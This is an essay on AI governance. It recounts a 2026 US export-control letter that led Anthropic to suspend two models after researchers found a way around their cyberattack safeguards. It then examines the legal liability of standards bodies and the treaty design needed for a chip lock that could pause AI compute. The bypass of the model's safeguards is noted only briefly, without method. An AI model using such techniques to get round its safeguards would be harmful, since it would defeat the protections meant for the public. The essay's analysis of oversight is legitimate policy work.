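In June 2026 the American government stopped two of the most capable AI models within hours, using a letter and no lock at all. On 9 June the American company Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, arrived three days later:

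| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic receives the letter at 5:21 p.m. and disables both models for all customers that evening |
| 15 June | Anthropic's engineers meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 23 June | A company called Legion Legaltech challenges the order in court |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets a list of American organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
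| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic could supply the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the copy of his letter that Bloomberg obtained, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. He did not order Anthropic to switch the models off for everyone, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it cut off Americans as well. According to Gizmodo, it had less than 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

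The government and the company agree on what the order required but not on whether it was justified. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which had exposed a few minor flaws that other models could also find. Eighteen days later it added that the model had in one case produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company had tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all could do the same.

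Supporters of the order described a more serious danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as claiming that the technique could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government had assessed the risk itself, according to S&P Global (2026). The government does not appear to have published that assessment, so outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth.

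Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence and takes effect immediately. The department does not have to consult the public first, and Kessler said it did not need approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes earlier letters of this kind to companies selling chip technology to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this one the first known American use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model.

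The legal basis was doubtful. An American company can "export" technology by releasing it to a foreigner in the United States. But a customer of Fable 5 sends questions and receives answers without ever seeing the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release is a considerable stretch, partly because the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

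Anthropic obeyed anyway, and Commerce lifted the controls before any court had ruled on them. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Lutnick told Reuters Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and work with the government on future releases. OpenAI limited the release of its next model to approved partners after only a request from the White House, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026). The threat of penalties was evidently enough to make companies cooperate, regardless of how a court might later have ruled.

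The order was much narrower than a soft pause, because it left Anthropic's computers and its other models running. The Commerce Department also has far less power over a Chinese laboratory than over a company in San Francisco. The government gave up consistency for speed, since Anthropic's rivals could go on selling models that, according to Anthropic, could find the same flaws. Anthropic observed afterwards that governments had no agreed standard for when to act, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The standard would score a technique for defeating safeguards on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works, and how easy it is to use and to find. Standards bodies could contribute to that work, but the government had acted without an agreed standard.

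The episode would make foreign governments more interested in an international signer. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) argues that reliance on American AI became a strategic weakness once users abroad could lose access overnight. But Washington could use the same kind of letter against an international lock, requiring Nvidia to get a licence before exporting chips that carried a foreign signer's key or sending foreign customers the firmware that maintained the lock. Its legal argument would be stronger than it was against Anthropic, because chips and firmware do cross borders.

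### ASME v. Hydrolevel

Courts can also hold a standards body financially liable for its decisions, as happened to ASME in a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1982. The dispute concerned a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market. A small competitor, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a short time delay, and in early 1971 it won an important McDonnell & Miller customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company.

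ASME's boiler code required the device to cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible point on the gauge. McDonnell & Miller used ASME's procedure for answering questions about the code:

1. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice-president, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and his colleagues met the chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer, and planned a question about time delays.
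2. McDonnell & Miller sent the question to ASME, whose staff passed it to Hardin.
3. Hardin prepared the reply without consulting the subcommittee, which ASME's rules allowed if the reply was "unofficial". It advised that the device should act immediately, and that with a time delay there was no assurance that the water would stay at a safe level. An ASME employee signed it on the society's letterhead.
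4. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the letter to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

Hydrolevel heard about the letter from a former customer in 1972 and asked ASME to correct it. James, by then chairman of the subcommittee, stayed out of its discussion but helped draft a crucial sentence of the new reply. ASME conceded that the code did not forbid time delays but also confirmed the intent of the first letter, and Hydrolevel continued to struggle.

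Hydrolevel sued in 1975. The insurer and McDonnell & Miller's parent company settled for $800,000 in total, but ASME went to trial, and the jury awarded $3.3 million. The judge deducted the settlements, tripled the remainder under American antitrust law, and ordered ASME to pay $7.5 million. An appeals court upheld ASME's liability but told the lower court to reconsider the amount.

In May 1982 the Supreme Court upheld liability by six votes to three. ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The majority held it liable anyway because Hardin and James had appeared to act with ASME's authority, and customers had believed the letter for that reason. The majority also reasoned that making the society pay would encourage it to supervise its volunteers. ASME's non-profit status didn't protect it either, and the majority called the society "in reality an extra-governmental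 agency". ASME reportedly settled for $4.75 million.

### Why ruling on products is riskier than writing rules

ASME had published its boiler code for decades, but its liability came from one letter about one kind of device. A written rule applies to everyone, and governments and buyers decide separately whether to use it, so a company that loses sales has difficulty proving that the standards body caused the loss. A ruling on a product singles out its seller, and fewer people usually check it. Hardin needed only one staff member to issue his first reply.

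The 1988 Supreme Court case *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* shows the difference. Indian Head made plastic pipes for electrical wiring and wanted the National Fire Protection Association to allow them in its electrical code. Allied Tube, which made steel pipes, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to attend the association's annual meeting and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube recruited 155 of them. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head won a lawsuit against Allied Tube for its part in packing the meeting. It did not sue the association, which had only written a rule.

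Congress later reduced the risk for standards bodies with a 2004 law. An organization that notifies the government of its standards work pays actual rather than triple damages if it loses an antitrust case over that work. The law covers writing and interpreting standards and using them to assess products. Refusing to renew a developer's licence might count as assessing a product, but refusing to sign for any chip in the world almost certainly wouldn't.

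### What a signer could owe

A signer without legal immunity would probably face lawsuits in several countries within days of a pause. Based on the earlier examples, a scheme might cover five million chips that cost $30,000 each. If owners wrote them off over five years, each idle week would cost roughly $577 million in depreciation, and a 12-week pause would cost $6.9 billion, before counting lost sales. An operator with a budget of $20 million a year would need almost 29 years of that budget to pay for the first week.

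The signer would have reasonable defences:

- It may never have promised to sign. A chip owner with no contract would have to find some other duty that the signer had broken.
- Many legal systems limit claims for financial loss when nobody has suffered injury and nothing is broken, and an idle chip is undamaged.
- If the scheme charged a fee to enrol each chip, the enrolment contract could exclude liability for a pause.

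None of these would stop an antitrust claim. If employees of competing companies had taken part in the decision, the owners would argue that competitors had agreed to shut them down. Offline licensing would be riskier for the signer than Buterin's weekly signature, because refusing one developer's licence would look much like Hardin's letter. A signer that had followed a published test and kept company employees out of the decision would have a good chance of winning, but would still have to pay lawyers for years.

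Owners could also ask a judge for an urgent order requiring the signer to resume signing while the case continued. The judge would in effect be deciding whether the pause could go on, probably without the expertise or confidential evidence the signer had used.

The risk of lawsuits would push a signer towards signing. If it withheld a signature by mistake, the owners of the compute could calculate their losses and would have the money to sue. If it signed by mistake and a catastrophe followed, victims would struggle to prove that one signature had caused it. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the signer to authorize compute in doubtful cases, which are the cases the scheme exists for.

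### What a treaty or statute would have to supply

Governments would need to agree on at least the following:

1. **The lock.** Chipmakers must install it and may not change the keys or the check without the signers' approval. Factories may not make industrial AI chips without it.
2. **Removal.** Each country makes it a crime to remove the lock, applies that law to its own agencies and admits inspectors.
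3. **Authority.** A named body may withhold authorization under a stated test.
4. **Immunity.** Owners may not sue the signers or their staff for decisions made under that test, except in cases such as bribery.
5. **Appeals.** Owners can take a complaint to a special tribunal with access to confidential evidence, and a fund compensates them for proven mistakes.
6. **Non-interference.** No government may order a signer on its territory to sign or refuse.

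The immunity clause would need careful drafting. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), Indian farmers and fishermen sued an arm of the World Bank over a power plant it had financed. The Supreme Court held that, under the general American law on international organizations, such bodies have only the immunity that foreign governments have, which doesn't cover commercial activity. Signing authorizations for a fee could look commercial. Switzerland can grant immunity to some international bodies that are not purely intergovernmental, and ISO might qualify because many of its members are state agencies. A Swiss grant would not bind an American court, however.

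The US Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give to private organizations. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In June 2025, it allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy because a federal agency kept final authority. A law that gave ISO or the IEEE final authority over American data centres would look more like the coal law. Congress could avoid this problem by letting an agency overrule the signer, but the American government could then end any pause by itself, and China would have little reason to keep its own locks in place.
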